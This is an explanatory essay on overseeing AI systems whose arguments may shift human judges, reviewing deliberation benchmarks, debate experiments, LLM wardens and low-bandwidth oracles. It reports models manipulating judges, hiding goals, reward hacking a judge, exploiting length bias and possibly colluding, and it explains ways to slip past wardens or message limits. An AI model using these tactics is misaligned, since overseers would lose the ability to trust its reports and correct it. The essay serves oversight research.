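Suppose a well-run trial finds that working with an AI system for a month lowers the average weight judges give to safety from 0.70 to 0.65. The trial can establish that the AI caused the change, but not whether the judges have learned something or been corrupted. The change is in their priorities, so checking the facts won't settle which happened, and the overseer needs another standard.

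*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing AI influence with what happens when people deliberate. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree, and then survey them again.

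In *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading AI models. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The 65 proposals came from four American deliberative polls and covered subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone. In the policy conversations, the only standing instruction was not to reveal the model's name or maker.

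The proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with AI. The travel group showed no such pattern, so discussing the issues probably caused it. The models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated GPT-5 well below the rest on most qualities. People's opinion of a model was therefore a poor guide to its influence on them.

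People's opinions moved closer together after deliberation but slightly further apart after talking to an AI, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The AI conversations also did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, as deliberation had. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given people the answers they wanted, which would push those with opposite views further apart, but they did not test this.

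One advantage of using deliberation as a standard is that nobody has to decide in advance which way opinions should move. People who disagree about taxes can still agree that hearing both sides is a fair way to make up their minds. Participants also learn about the subject and meet people who will argue back.

A process can produce the same results as a fair one without being fair. For example, an AI could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by flattering them or inventing statistics. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may differ, and they advise against training models to match the polls because a model could learn to reproduce the outcome by other means.

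A correlation can also miss a bias that shifts support for every proposal by the same amount. Suppose deliberation changes support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, and an AI changes it by +1, +2 and +3. The two sets of changes correlate perfectly, yet the AI's are all 2 points higher, which turns a fall in support for the first proposal into a rise. An AI that made judges more lenient about every plan would produce this kind of uniform shift. An overseer should therefore compare the size and direction of each shift as well as the correlation.

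The deliberative polls are open to question. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can do this with complete neutrality. They also note that the ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, that all their data are American, and that polls go out of date. They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much. An AI might also give people accurate information that a poll's organisers had missed, and it would be wrong to count the resulting difference from the poll results against the AI.

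The standard fits judges of AI outputs less well than it fits citizens. A verdict on whether a program works, for example, should be assessed by whether it is correct, and a discussion group can reach the wrong verdict. Agreement is also less valuable among judges than it may be among voters, because an organisation that asks several people to review a plan wants them to notice different problems.

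Deliberation works better for questions of priority, such as how much safety a company should give up for a more useful product. The company could ask a group of judges and people who would bear the risks to discuss that question without the AI. If they also lowered the weight on safety from 0.70 to 0.65, as the judges who talked with the AI did, the AI's effect would look less alarming, although it could still have used bad arguments. If they raised it to 0.75, someone should read the AI's conversations with the judges to find out why the results differed.

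Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences from deliberation individually, especially those that benefit the company behind the model. For judges, the equivalent warning sign is a change that makes them more likely to approve the system's own work.

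## Whether a second AI can protect the judge

Overseers usually can't tell which judges an AI system has manipulated, so they may try to prevent manipulation by giving the judge a second AI. In debate, the second AI argues for the opposing answer. A newer proposal is a *warden*, which takes no side and privately warns the judge about manipulation.

### Why an opponent might help

In a debate between two AIs, each wins only if the other loses, so each gains by exposing any trick that is helping its opponent. This protects the judge only if exposing a trick is easier than getting away with one, and if the judge responds when told about it. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, trained debaters would end up telling the truth as convincingly as they could.

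"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each reply gives the person a relevant fact they didn't have.

An opponent should also help against attention steering. If a system mentions only the safety check its plan passed, the opponent can bring up the failed check in one sentence.

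Changes in values are harder to expose. Suppose Alice instead persuades the person that warm weather isn't worth caring about. Bob can say that Alice argued this only because Alaska is cold, which is a fair reason for suspicion. But if the person has stopped caring about the weather, the warning may seem irrelevant, and Bob has no missing fact to offer. He could argue that warmth does matter, but then the person's priorities may depend on which debater is more persuasive.

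Sometimes the opponent has no reason to object to manipulation. Suppose two debaters defend rival plans, and a plan needs a total score of 60 to pass. Both plans score 40 for safety, while plan A scores 80 for usefulness and plan B scores 75. The judge starts with weights of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on usefulness, which give A 52 and B 50.5. Both debaters then describe safety rules as red tape, and the judge's weights shift to 0.4 on safety and 0.6 on usefulness. A now gets 64 and B gets 61, so both plans pass. B's debater has little to gain by defending the original weights because A wins either way.

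In the theoretical paper *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose among truthful arguments to shape what else the judge takes away. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might also work together to deceive the judge. Many experiments use two copies of the same model, and if both have learned the same habits, such as flattery, they could mislead the judge in the same direction without planning to.

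### Debates with human judges

The first experiments with short debates did not make judges more accurate. Researchers had more success when they gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported good results with skilled human debaters, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) with language models. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), both studies found that judges were less accurate under consultancy, where the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, than under debate.

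An opponent can prevent only some of a judge's mistakes. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges in consultancies usually went wrong because they couldn't get the key evidence out of the consultant. An opponent can supply that evidence, but the judge still has to notice it. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the debates between humans that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had stopped the debate after one round. Khan and colleagues blamed most wrong verdicts in their debates on the honest debater, who had often picked poor quotations.

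Two later studies tested whether debate helps people who start out with mistaken beliefs. In one, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims about the disease. The judges questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy acting as a consultant.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known developments in science and technology. About half of their judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge saw one debate, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

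| Study | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, judges' final accuracy was 10 points higher after debates than after consultancies. The difference came mainly from judges with mainstream views, who were 15 points more accurate after debates. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, so the second AI mostly helped by keeping them from abandoning correct answers. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which could have been due to chance.

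The 16-point rise in the 2026 result is weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group began below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so part of its rise may be a return to that level. The experiments averaged about 100 people each, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also be random variation.

Pooling the judges' verdicts after a debate helped more than having them discuss it. When Carro and colleagues combined verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges produced no measurable gain, and neither did letting a judge deliberate with two more AI systems, each arguing for one of the answers.

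All these studies tested judges on questions of fact, so a judge who reached the right answer would have counted as a success even if the debate had also changed the judge's priorities.

### An adviser who is usually right

A consultant that is wrong half the time is a poor adviser, and comparing debate with it can make debate look better than it would against an ordinary AI system. From Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges gave the right verdict in 84% of consultancies where the consultant defended the truth and in 37% of those where it did not. If a consultant defended the truth with probability q and judges reacted to it in the same way, their accuracy would be

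$$0.84q + 0.37(1 - q)$$

This reaches debate's 70% accuracy when q is about 0.7. If the consultant is more reliable than that, judges would on average do better without the opponent. But the main argument for debate is that it raises accuracy from 37% to about 70% when the consultant is wrong.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) think researchers should compare oversight methods with a model that argues for its own best answer. They knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model used this way.

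Their own attempts also failed. In the first, 192 people answered hard questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69%. When people also saw a short AI-written argument for each answer, a minimal debate, they were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time, and the other group 74%.

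After their research, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Some participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

Finding nothing is a reason for some extra confidence. Suppose a judge thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and research would expose a wrong answer 40% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If the research finds nothing, the judge should now be

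$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.6} \approx 83\%$$

sure. But across all the wrong answers, this judge's confidence should still fall on average, because 40% of the searches would reduce it to zero. In the experiment it rose, so ordinary caution doesn't explain the result. There were only 12 wrong answers, though, and experts thought that just 39% of the research questions for them were likely to point a non-expert the right way. Some of the evidence people found may have been misleading in itself.

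GPT-4's advice on checking its work didn't help, even though the advice wasn't meant to persuade anyone to keep believing GPT-4. A judge who asks the system under review how to check its work may do a lot of research and end up trusting the system more.

### When checking a few claims backfires

Judges could instead check the debaters' claims against an independent source. This should help if they check enough claims, but one small experiment with language models as judges suggests that checking a few can be worse than checking none.

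The debates were about three invented worlds. Both debaters had a page-long description of the world, and the judge did not. The judge could, however, ask another model whether the description supported a particular claim. These are the shares of debates that the dishonest debater won:

| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
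| Smaller model | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39.

The larger model usually went wrong because the answer to its question discredited one of the honest debater's claims that was true or nearly true. In one case the judge asked whether an institution had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said it had paid and didn't mention a dispute, but the checking model answered no. The smaller model more often asked about a claim from the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, and when the checking model confirmed it, took that as a sign that the whole argument was sound.

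A better checking model might fix the first problem. The second is a form of attention steering, which a persuasive system could use deliberately by including a few true but unimportant statements that are easy to verify. The experiment used fairly weak models and no people. Still, a reviewer with time to check only two claims should probably choose those the conclusion depends on most, rather than the easiest.

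### When debaters exploit the judge

A debater can also win by learning what the judge likes. An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), tested four models on 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas. The researchers first recorded which side each model took, then described a judge who was likely to disagree and let the model choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. If both debaters could choose freely, they might both defend what the judge already believes, leaving nobody to argue the other side.

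When debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage in nearly every pairing of models. It could answer everything its opponent had said, and nobody could answer its last statement. A developer can deal with this by having both sides submit their statements at the same time and swapping the order in which judges read them.

The same study somewhat supports the idea that lying is harder, because models won more often when defending the side they had originally taken. But the judge was another language model, which the researchers told to be objective, so the experiment shows how models choose their arguments, but not whether those arguments would change a person's moral views.

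Training a model on a judge's verdicts makes it more likely to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model as the reward. Without an opponent, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3%.

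In preliminary runs, though, the critic itself manipulated the judge. Its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The judge was an AI, but length plausibly sways people too, since an AI became much less persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write less and more slowly.

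An opponent also needs to know more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That is a reason to use a powerful critic, but a powerful critic may also be better at misleading the judge.

Debate seems to cope better than some alternatives as the gap in ability grows. Engels and colleagues estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed when the final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, the stronger player would be expected to score about ten points for each point the opponent scored at that gap. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three kinds of oversight. A method that fails almost half the time is not safe, and the rates fell further for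 stronger systems. The tests also used AI judges rather than human ones.

UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a partial remedy for judges who make consistent mistakes. Suppose Alice argues that a plan is safe and Bob argues that it isn't. Bob may overturn the human's answers to a small share of questions, say 1%. If Alice can still win, her case doesn't depend on a few mistaken answers.

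It is unclear which questions the 1% refers to. People may be wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, but trained debaters could steer almost every debate towards that 1%. The remedy also depends on the human's answer to each question being either right or wrong. If a debater has persuaded the judge to care less about safety, the judge may answer every factual question correctly and still approve a plan they would once have rejected.

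### A warden for the judge

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second AI, the warden, that doesn't argue for an answer. After each message from the first AI, the warden reads the conversation and either privately warns the user or stays silent. It can't block or rewrite anything, and it doesn't see the first AI's private reasoning.

Each of 120 people had four conversations with an AI, about hiring someone, choosing an investment, pitching a business strategy and giving a coding agent access to files. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate or buy a high-fee fund. Half the participants had a warden.

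The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced its success rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the tasks and by 19 points in hiring, where the difference was not statistically significant. It did this despite being an older and weaker model than the manipulator.

The researchers also ran thousands of simulated conversations in 14 situations, with language models in place of the users. The warden cut manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. A warden no more capable than the simulated user did almost as well as one as capable as the manipulator (manipulators succeeded 13.5% of the time, compared with 10.8%). This is encouraging, because a developer may have better reasons to trust a small, well-tested model than a powerful new one. But individual simulated users predicted poorly what real people did.

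The warden also made people warier of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the decision that suited the task 8.6 points less often than people without one. In the simulations, the drop was 14.8 points. In hiring, for example, the warden too often treated ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

Whether a warden improves decisions overall depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose a share p of conversations are manipulative and both kinds of mistake are equally costly. Using the results with real people, the warden does more good than harm if

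$$35.0p > 8.6(1 - p)$$

This holds when p is above about 20%. If falling for manipulation is ten times as bad as rejecting good advice, the threshold drops to about 2.4%. So a warden makes more sense for approving access to a production system than for everyday advice from an AI that is rarely manipulative. The 8.6 points may overstate the harm, since some people refused to give an honest coding agent access to a folder but offered it the specific files it needed, which is arguably better practice.

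### Who checks the warden

A warden can protect a judge only by influencing them, so it is a second source of persuasion, with its own errors and biases. Participants were inclined to trust it, rating their trust at 3.9 out of 5. Wachowiak and colleagues note that a warden might be more suspicious of some value systems or groups of people than of others.

Something similar may have happened in the investment task. The warden strengthened some people's existing wish to avoid the worst outcome and treated an honest adviser's interest in average returns as possible manipulation. How much weight to give the worst case is partly a matter of values. The participants' assigned goal was to maximise their returns, so the warden encouraged some of them to use a different standard. Nobody tested whether this affected how they thought about risk afterwards.

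It is also unclear why the warnings worked. People might have become more careful because a warden was there, or because any warning made them suspicious, regardless of its content. Simulations suggested that the content matters, but a test that gave some people warnings at random moments could settle the question. If random warnings worked equally well, the warden would be making people refuse more often without helping them recognise manipulation.

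The manipulators in this study were ordinary models following instructions, and none had learned to get past a warden. The hardest test would be a system trained on the verdicts of judges who had wardens, because the training would reward any manipulation the wardens missed. The filter that Williams and colleagues tried on their booking assistant had this problem. Training the warden on judges' ratings would also be risky, because it might learn to give warnings that judges like.

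A developer can test a warden directly by mixing conversations known to be honest or manipulative into its work and counting its mistakes, whereas adding another AI to watch the warden would only create another AI that needs checking. Keeping the warden's job narrow would also help. The judge can check a warning such as "the summary leaves out the second safety check" by inspecting the evidence, but would have to take a recommendation to reject the plan on trust.

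The same approach could catch some changes in the judge's values. If the judge wrote down a weight of 0.7 on safety before the review and now uses 0.4, the warden can point out the difference without arguing for either number. The judge may still prefer 0.4, but they will know they have changed their mind and can ask someone who hasn't read the AI's arguments to look at the decision.

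## Restricted-bandwidth interfaces

An opponent or a warden protects the judge by giving them more to read. A developer could instead allow any AI to send the judge only very small messages, in the hope that these are too small to manipulate them.

An interface can restrict the AI in at least four ways, and something can get past each of them:

| Restriction | Example | What can still get through |
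|---|---|---|
| Size of each message | At most 50 words | An argument spread over several messages |
| Speed | A 90-second wait before each reply | The same argument, more slowly |
| Answer format | Yes or no, or a choice from a list | A choice that favours the system |
| The judge's memory | A new judge for each message | Whatever a single message can do |

These restrictions depend on each other. A size limit does little if the judge reads a thousand short messages and remembers them all. Using a new judge for each message doesn't help much either if one message can run to fifty pages. A delay before each reply reduces how much the AI can send only if the review has a time limit. In a 14-minute conversation, for example, a 90-second delay allows at most nine replies.

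### Splitting a task among judges

Paul Christiano uses the term *security amplification* for splitting questions up so that no judge sees an attack. An attack here means messages that make someone stop cooperating. The plan in *Universality and security amplification* depends on even the simplest attack being more complex than the pieces. An attack on the whole group would have to work despite the splitting, so it should be harder to build than an attack on one person. Christiano hopes to repeat the step, making groups out of groups, until the simplest attack is too complex for anyone to produce.

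Christiano measures complexity by how rarely a question would come up. If someone choosing questions at random, in a variety of sensible ways, would produce question Q with probability μ(Q), its complexity in bits is

$$k(Q) = -\log_2 \mu(Q)$$

A question with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being asked has a complexity of about 10 bits. A long but common question can therefore be simpler than a short, strange one. Christiano was sure that someone would find a better definition, but this one is enough to show when splitting helps.

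The question "When did this event happen?" might come up when someone asks whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. A judge who sees only the question about the date can't tell which larger question it came from, and this missing information makes it simpler than the original. On Christiano's rough analysis, if a question splits into 16 pieces, each piece has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original, so it must fit at least 32 equally likely original questions. A piece that leaves out less may be no simpler than the original.

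Low-bandwidth oversight restricts each judge to a small, finite set of possible inputs, which has to include answers from other judges as well as the original questions. A judge can pass material on without reading it. Suppose an AI submits a 300-page plan for a chemical plant. One judge sees the question "Is [document] safe?", where the brackets stand for a plan this judge can't open, and asks other judges about fires, leaks and power cuts. Many steps later, a judge sees only "Is 40 more than 35?" and answers yes, without knowing that the numbers are the pressure a valve can withstand and the pressure it will face.

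### How small is small enough?

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries would not contain an attack, felt fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. A message that picks out one item from a set of N carries log₂ N bits, so these figures convert to

$$\log_2 10^8 \approx 26.6 \qquad \log_2 10^{30} \approx 99.7$$

or about 27 and 100 bits. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are exactly 10⁸ possible two-word messages, and 10³⁰ corresponds to a free choice of seven or eight words. Most of those combinations are nonsense, so a list of sensible messages could include some longer ones. But a judge at the safe end would still see something more like a crossword clue than an argument.

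The safe figure is based on how many tests people could run. Christiano estimated that a person writing one test question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people about 2 million. Testers who put some effort into looking for attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling. If the factor were 50, ten people could do the equivalent of 100 million random tests a year. At that rate, 10³⁰ random tests would take them 10²² years.

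If a judge will only ever face 100 million inputs, a developer could also collect an answer to each one in advance and store them in a table, which would take about 500 person-years at Christiano's rate. A computer could then look up the answers in place of the judge. This gives a way to check whether a proposal is realistic, because if a job seems too hard for any number of copies of that table working together, low-bandwidth judges can't do it either.

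The table also has an advantage over a person, because nothing an AI writes can tire it, flatter it or persuade it to care less about safety. But it would preserve any moral mistakes made by the people who filled it in. Filling it in would take 500 years of work, so many people would have to share the task, and they would not all give safety the same weight.

### A debate settled by one pixel

Irving and colleagues illustrate how a judge can settle a large question using a tiny piece of evidence. In their game about a hidden picture, Alice truthfully says it shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob can't admit there is an eye there, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. Bob must invent another explanation, and the argument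 narrows until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, which Alice reveals.

Letting each side reveal only one pixel does little to hinder an honest debater. If one debater, Alice, lies about the colour of a pixel, the other, Bob, can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, he in effect concedes that she is right.

A pixel in an ordinary colour image takes 24 bits, which is within Christiano's safe limit, but the judge also reads the whole argument, which exceeds it. A debater could therefore still flatter or confuse the judge. A stricter version would show each judge only a small part of the debate. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory this can be enough, just as an amateur can judge a game of Go between experts by checking that each move is legal and looking at the final board. But the researchers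 warn that people who judge this way may make more mistakes.

The judge in their digit experiment really was restricted, because the image classifier saw a few pixels and the two claimed answers but no arguments. Its accuracy depended on who chose the pixels, and on whether the dishonest debater had to name a false digit at the start:

| Pixels shown | Chosen at random | Debate, liar can change the false answer | Debate, liar names the false answer first |
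|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, making the liar commit to an answer raised accuracy by about 25 points. Allowing two more pixels without that rule raised it by only 15. If the digit is a 5 and the liar has committed to an 8, the honest debater can show the pixels that best separate the two, without having to rule out every other digit. The liar still won if any of the nine possible false digits fooled the judge, so the improvement didn't come from making the question easier.

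Limiting the judge to small inputs did not make it safe. Four pixels can be chosen from one of these 784-pixel images in about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ ways, which is 34 bits before counting each pixel's brightness. That is not far above Christiano's safe limit, yet the liar still won for about one image in seven. The rules may be part of the reason, because they probably hurt the honest debater more than the liar. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by pointing to a blank space where an 8 would have a line.

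### Choosing an answer from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose restricting the format of answers from an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions. Their worst-case assumptions are that the oracle is extremely intelligent, that it wants to escape human control, and that at least one thing it could say would eventually get people to release it. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can only choose from a list of answers that its designers believe are safe. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

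For example, someone might ask the oracle which company's shares will do best next week. It picks a name from a list and earns a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how that company ranks at the end of the week. The oracle gives no explanation, so it has no opportunity to argue for its choice.

An oracle that can only name a company can still influence events. If investors buy the company's shares because the oracle named it, the prediction has partly caused its own success. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

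They also suggest a way to ask about things that people can recognise but not define. To find the most promising research project on a list, a funder could fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice seemed. This brings back human judges, so the oracle again gains by picking whichever project will most impress them, and a project can produce thousands of pages for them to read.

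Restricting an AI to a form with one box to tick doesn't limit its communication much if the judge also has to read its 300-page plan, because the plan is a message too.

Another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, the *counterfactual oracle*, doesn't limit the length of the AI's answers but removes the incentive to persuade. Occasionally, at random, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system later rewards the oracle for how accurately it predicted what happened. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets no reward, so it gains nothing by influencing them.

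The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its predictions. In a small simulation, a company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 when the oracle publicly predicted 6. The oracle learned to predict profits perfectly when nobody read its predictions, but not when people did. The design also works only for questions whose answers a machine can eventually mark right or wrong, so a judge could not use it to find out whether a plan is fair.

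### Does manipulation need many words?

The case for low-bandwidth oversight depends on three claims: that harmful messages have to be long or complex, that people can check all the simple ones, and that splitting up a task doesn't ruin the work.

The claim about length is plausible for attacks in Christiano's sense, and Irving and colleagues relied on it when they proposed keeping debaters' statements short. But a judge who remains sane and cooperative can still reach a wrong verdict. The prosecutor in the earlier example needed an investigation with just two possible results, which is one bit per defendant, so a limit of 27 bits would not have affected him.

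A short message can also have a large effect if it draws on what the judge already knows and cares about. The four words "Children will die waiting" might persuade a judge to accept weaker safety tests for a new drug. Whoever writes the list of permitted messages would have to notice that sentence and decide whether it was a fair reminder or a form of pressure.

Memory is a more serious problem, because information adds up across the messages a judge remembers. Four messages from a set of 10⁸ carry 106 bits, which is already more than the amount Christiano considered unsafe. The lookup table also stops being a good substitute for the judge, because someone who remembers the last three messages may answer the fourth differently than if it had come alone. A table that covered every sequence of four would need 10³² entries.

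These totals measure how much an AI could say, not how much harm it would do. Four unrelated questions about valves are probably harmless, but an AI that wrote all four could design them to work together.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same risk with two oracles. Suppose designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they can't check the first half until they have both, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise checking and rewarding each answer before asking the next question. They also want each oracle to pursue only the reward for its next answer, so that it has no reason to use that answer to set up a later one.

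ARC, a research organisation that Christiano founded, makes a related point about the inside of neural networks. Breaking a network into simple parts doesn't rule out deception, because deception can arise from how the parts interact. One way to rule it out is to look at parts that are independent of each other as well as simple. Likewise, a thousand messages sent to a thousand different judges aren't independent if one AI wrote them all.

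A group of judges can go wrong even when nobody is attacking it. In one of Christiano's examples, a judge asks "What does the user want?" and passes the answer on with the question "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Together, these seemingly innocent questions amount to an instruction to pursue one description of the user's values as far as possible, even if the description is wrong.

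### Checking the list

The claim that people can check every simple message is strongest for dramatic failures. If a message made one tester in ten want to sabotage the project, others would probably notice.

Random tests are not enough. Suppose exactly one message in a set of 100 million is an attack. Testers who draw 100 million messages at random, with repeats, have a 37% chance of missing it. They can avoid this by testing every message in order, but a capable AI needs to find only one mistake in their results. People also differ, so a message that is safe for the testers may not be safe for a particular judge.

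Small changes in values are much harder to test for. By the earlier estimate, detecting a half-point shift in one rater takes about 158 ratings before a message and 158 after it. Testing 100 million messages this way would take more than 30 billion ratings, and the effects of each message on a rater would carry over to the next.

Replacing the judge after every message makes gradual value change less of a problem. If a message slightly lowers the weight a judge gives to safety, that judge is replaced after one verdict, so the changes can't build up. The message can still affect that one verdict. Replacing judges is therefore probably more useful against gradual value change than shortening messages, although no company could afford a new expert for every sentence of a technical review.

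### What splitting loses

Some skills can't be divided into smaller parts, and Wei Dai gives translation as an example. A translator who has read thousands of French sentences knows how to render a new one in English, but may be unable to explain that knowledge except by using it. Nobody can use it if no judge may see a whole sentence. Similarly, most people can recognise a friend in a photograph but could not list the features that distinguish the friend from someone who looks alike. An engineer may also sense that a design is wrong before knowing why.

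Christiano accepts this loss and proposes to keep splitting. Translations would get worse, and the judges might eventually know no French and be able to suggest only looking words up in a dictionary. The result is an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion or so most common questions.

Christiano hopes that enough of these weakened judges, working together, could learn to use knowledge they don't have. A group that knows no French could check which human translators are reliable and hire them. But this would expose the judges to long messages again, from the translators if not from the AI, and Christiano acknowledges that someone would have to weigh the benefits against the risks.

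Nobody has shown that such a group could handle arbitrarily hard problems. If it could, a table of answers to simple questions would be a sort of core for all reasoning. Christiano considered finding such a core an important problem for researchers interested in the philosophy of AI. If amplification works well, he gave even odds that it would use a core that people understand rather than a messy one learned from human behaviour.

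Some expert work can be divided into steps that a non-expert can judge. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. A judge who has never heard of these terms can still conclude that the free functor is unique. But Irving and colleagues note that many judgements require people to combine several lines of evidence, or to work with concepts nobody knows how to make precise.

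Judgements about values often can't be broken down into small factual questions. For example, no series of such questions will tell a judge whether safety should have a weight of 0.7. Someone could choose the weight in advance and have judges apply it to a plan piece by piece, but then nobody would look at the whole plan and realise the weight was a mistake.

Splitting also takes a lot of work. Suppose a question starts at 100 bits, and each round of splitting turns it into 16 pieces that are each 5 bits simpler. Getting down to 27 bits takes 15 rounds and produces 16¹⁵, or about 10¹⁸, pieces. Iterated amplification is meant to avoid most of this work by training a model to reproduce the combined answers after each round. But training can introduce new weaknesses, and limiting what human judges see does not prevent them.

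A system built this way would therefore probably be worse at some jobs than one trained on ordinary ratings, and cost more to train. A developer with competitors might not accept that. This objection is much weaker when a company needs only a few critical verdicts, such as whether to release a model, because it can tolerate a slow and clumsy process.

### When fewer messages mean less persuasion

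Economists have studied how much a limit on the number of messages reduces persuasion when the judge reasons perfectly and knows how the sender chooses what to reveal. In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, Aybas and Turkel (2019) extend the prosecutor's problem to a sender with a fixed number of possible messages. The limit has no effect once there are as many messages as actions the judge can choose, so two messages are enough for a verdict of approve or reject.

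When the judge has more than two possible actions, a bandwidth limit can matter a great deal. Suppose a machine has one of three faults, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and each needs a different repair. An engineer carries out a repair only if they are at least 80% sure it is the right one. An AI system diagnoses the fault and earns a reward whenever the engineer carries out any repair.

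If the AI has three messages, it can name the fault, and the engineer always makes the right repair. If it has only two, it does best by using one to recommend the repair for the most common fault. It sends that message in the 40% of cases where that repair is right and in another 10% of all cases, where it is wrong. An engineer who receives it is therefore exactly 80% sure that the repair is right, and makes it. An engineer who receives the other message does nothing.

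The limit cut the AI's success rate from 100% to 50%. But it also cut the engineer's rate of correct repairs from 100% to 40%, so the engineer was better off with the more persuasive AI.

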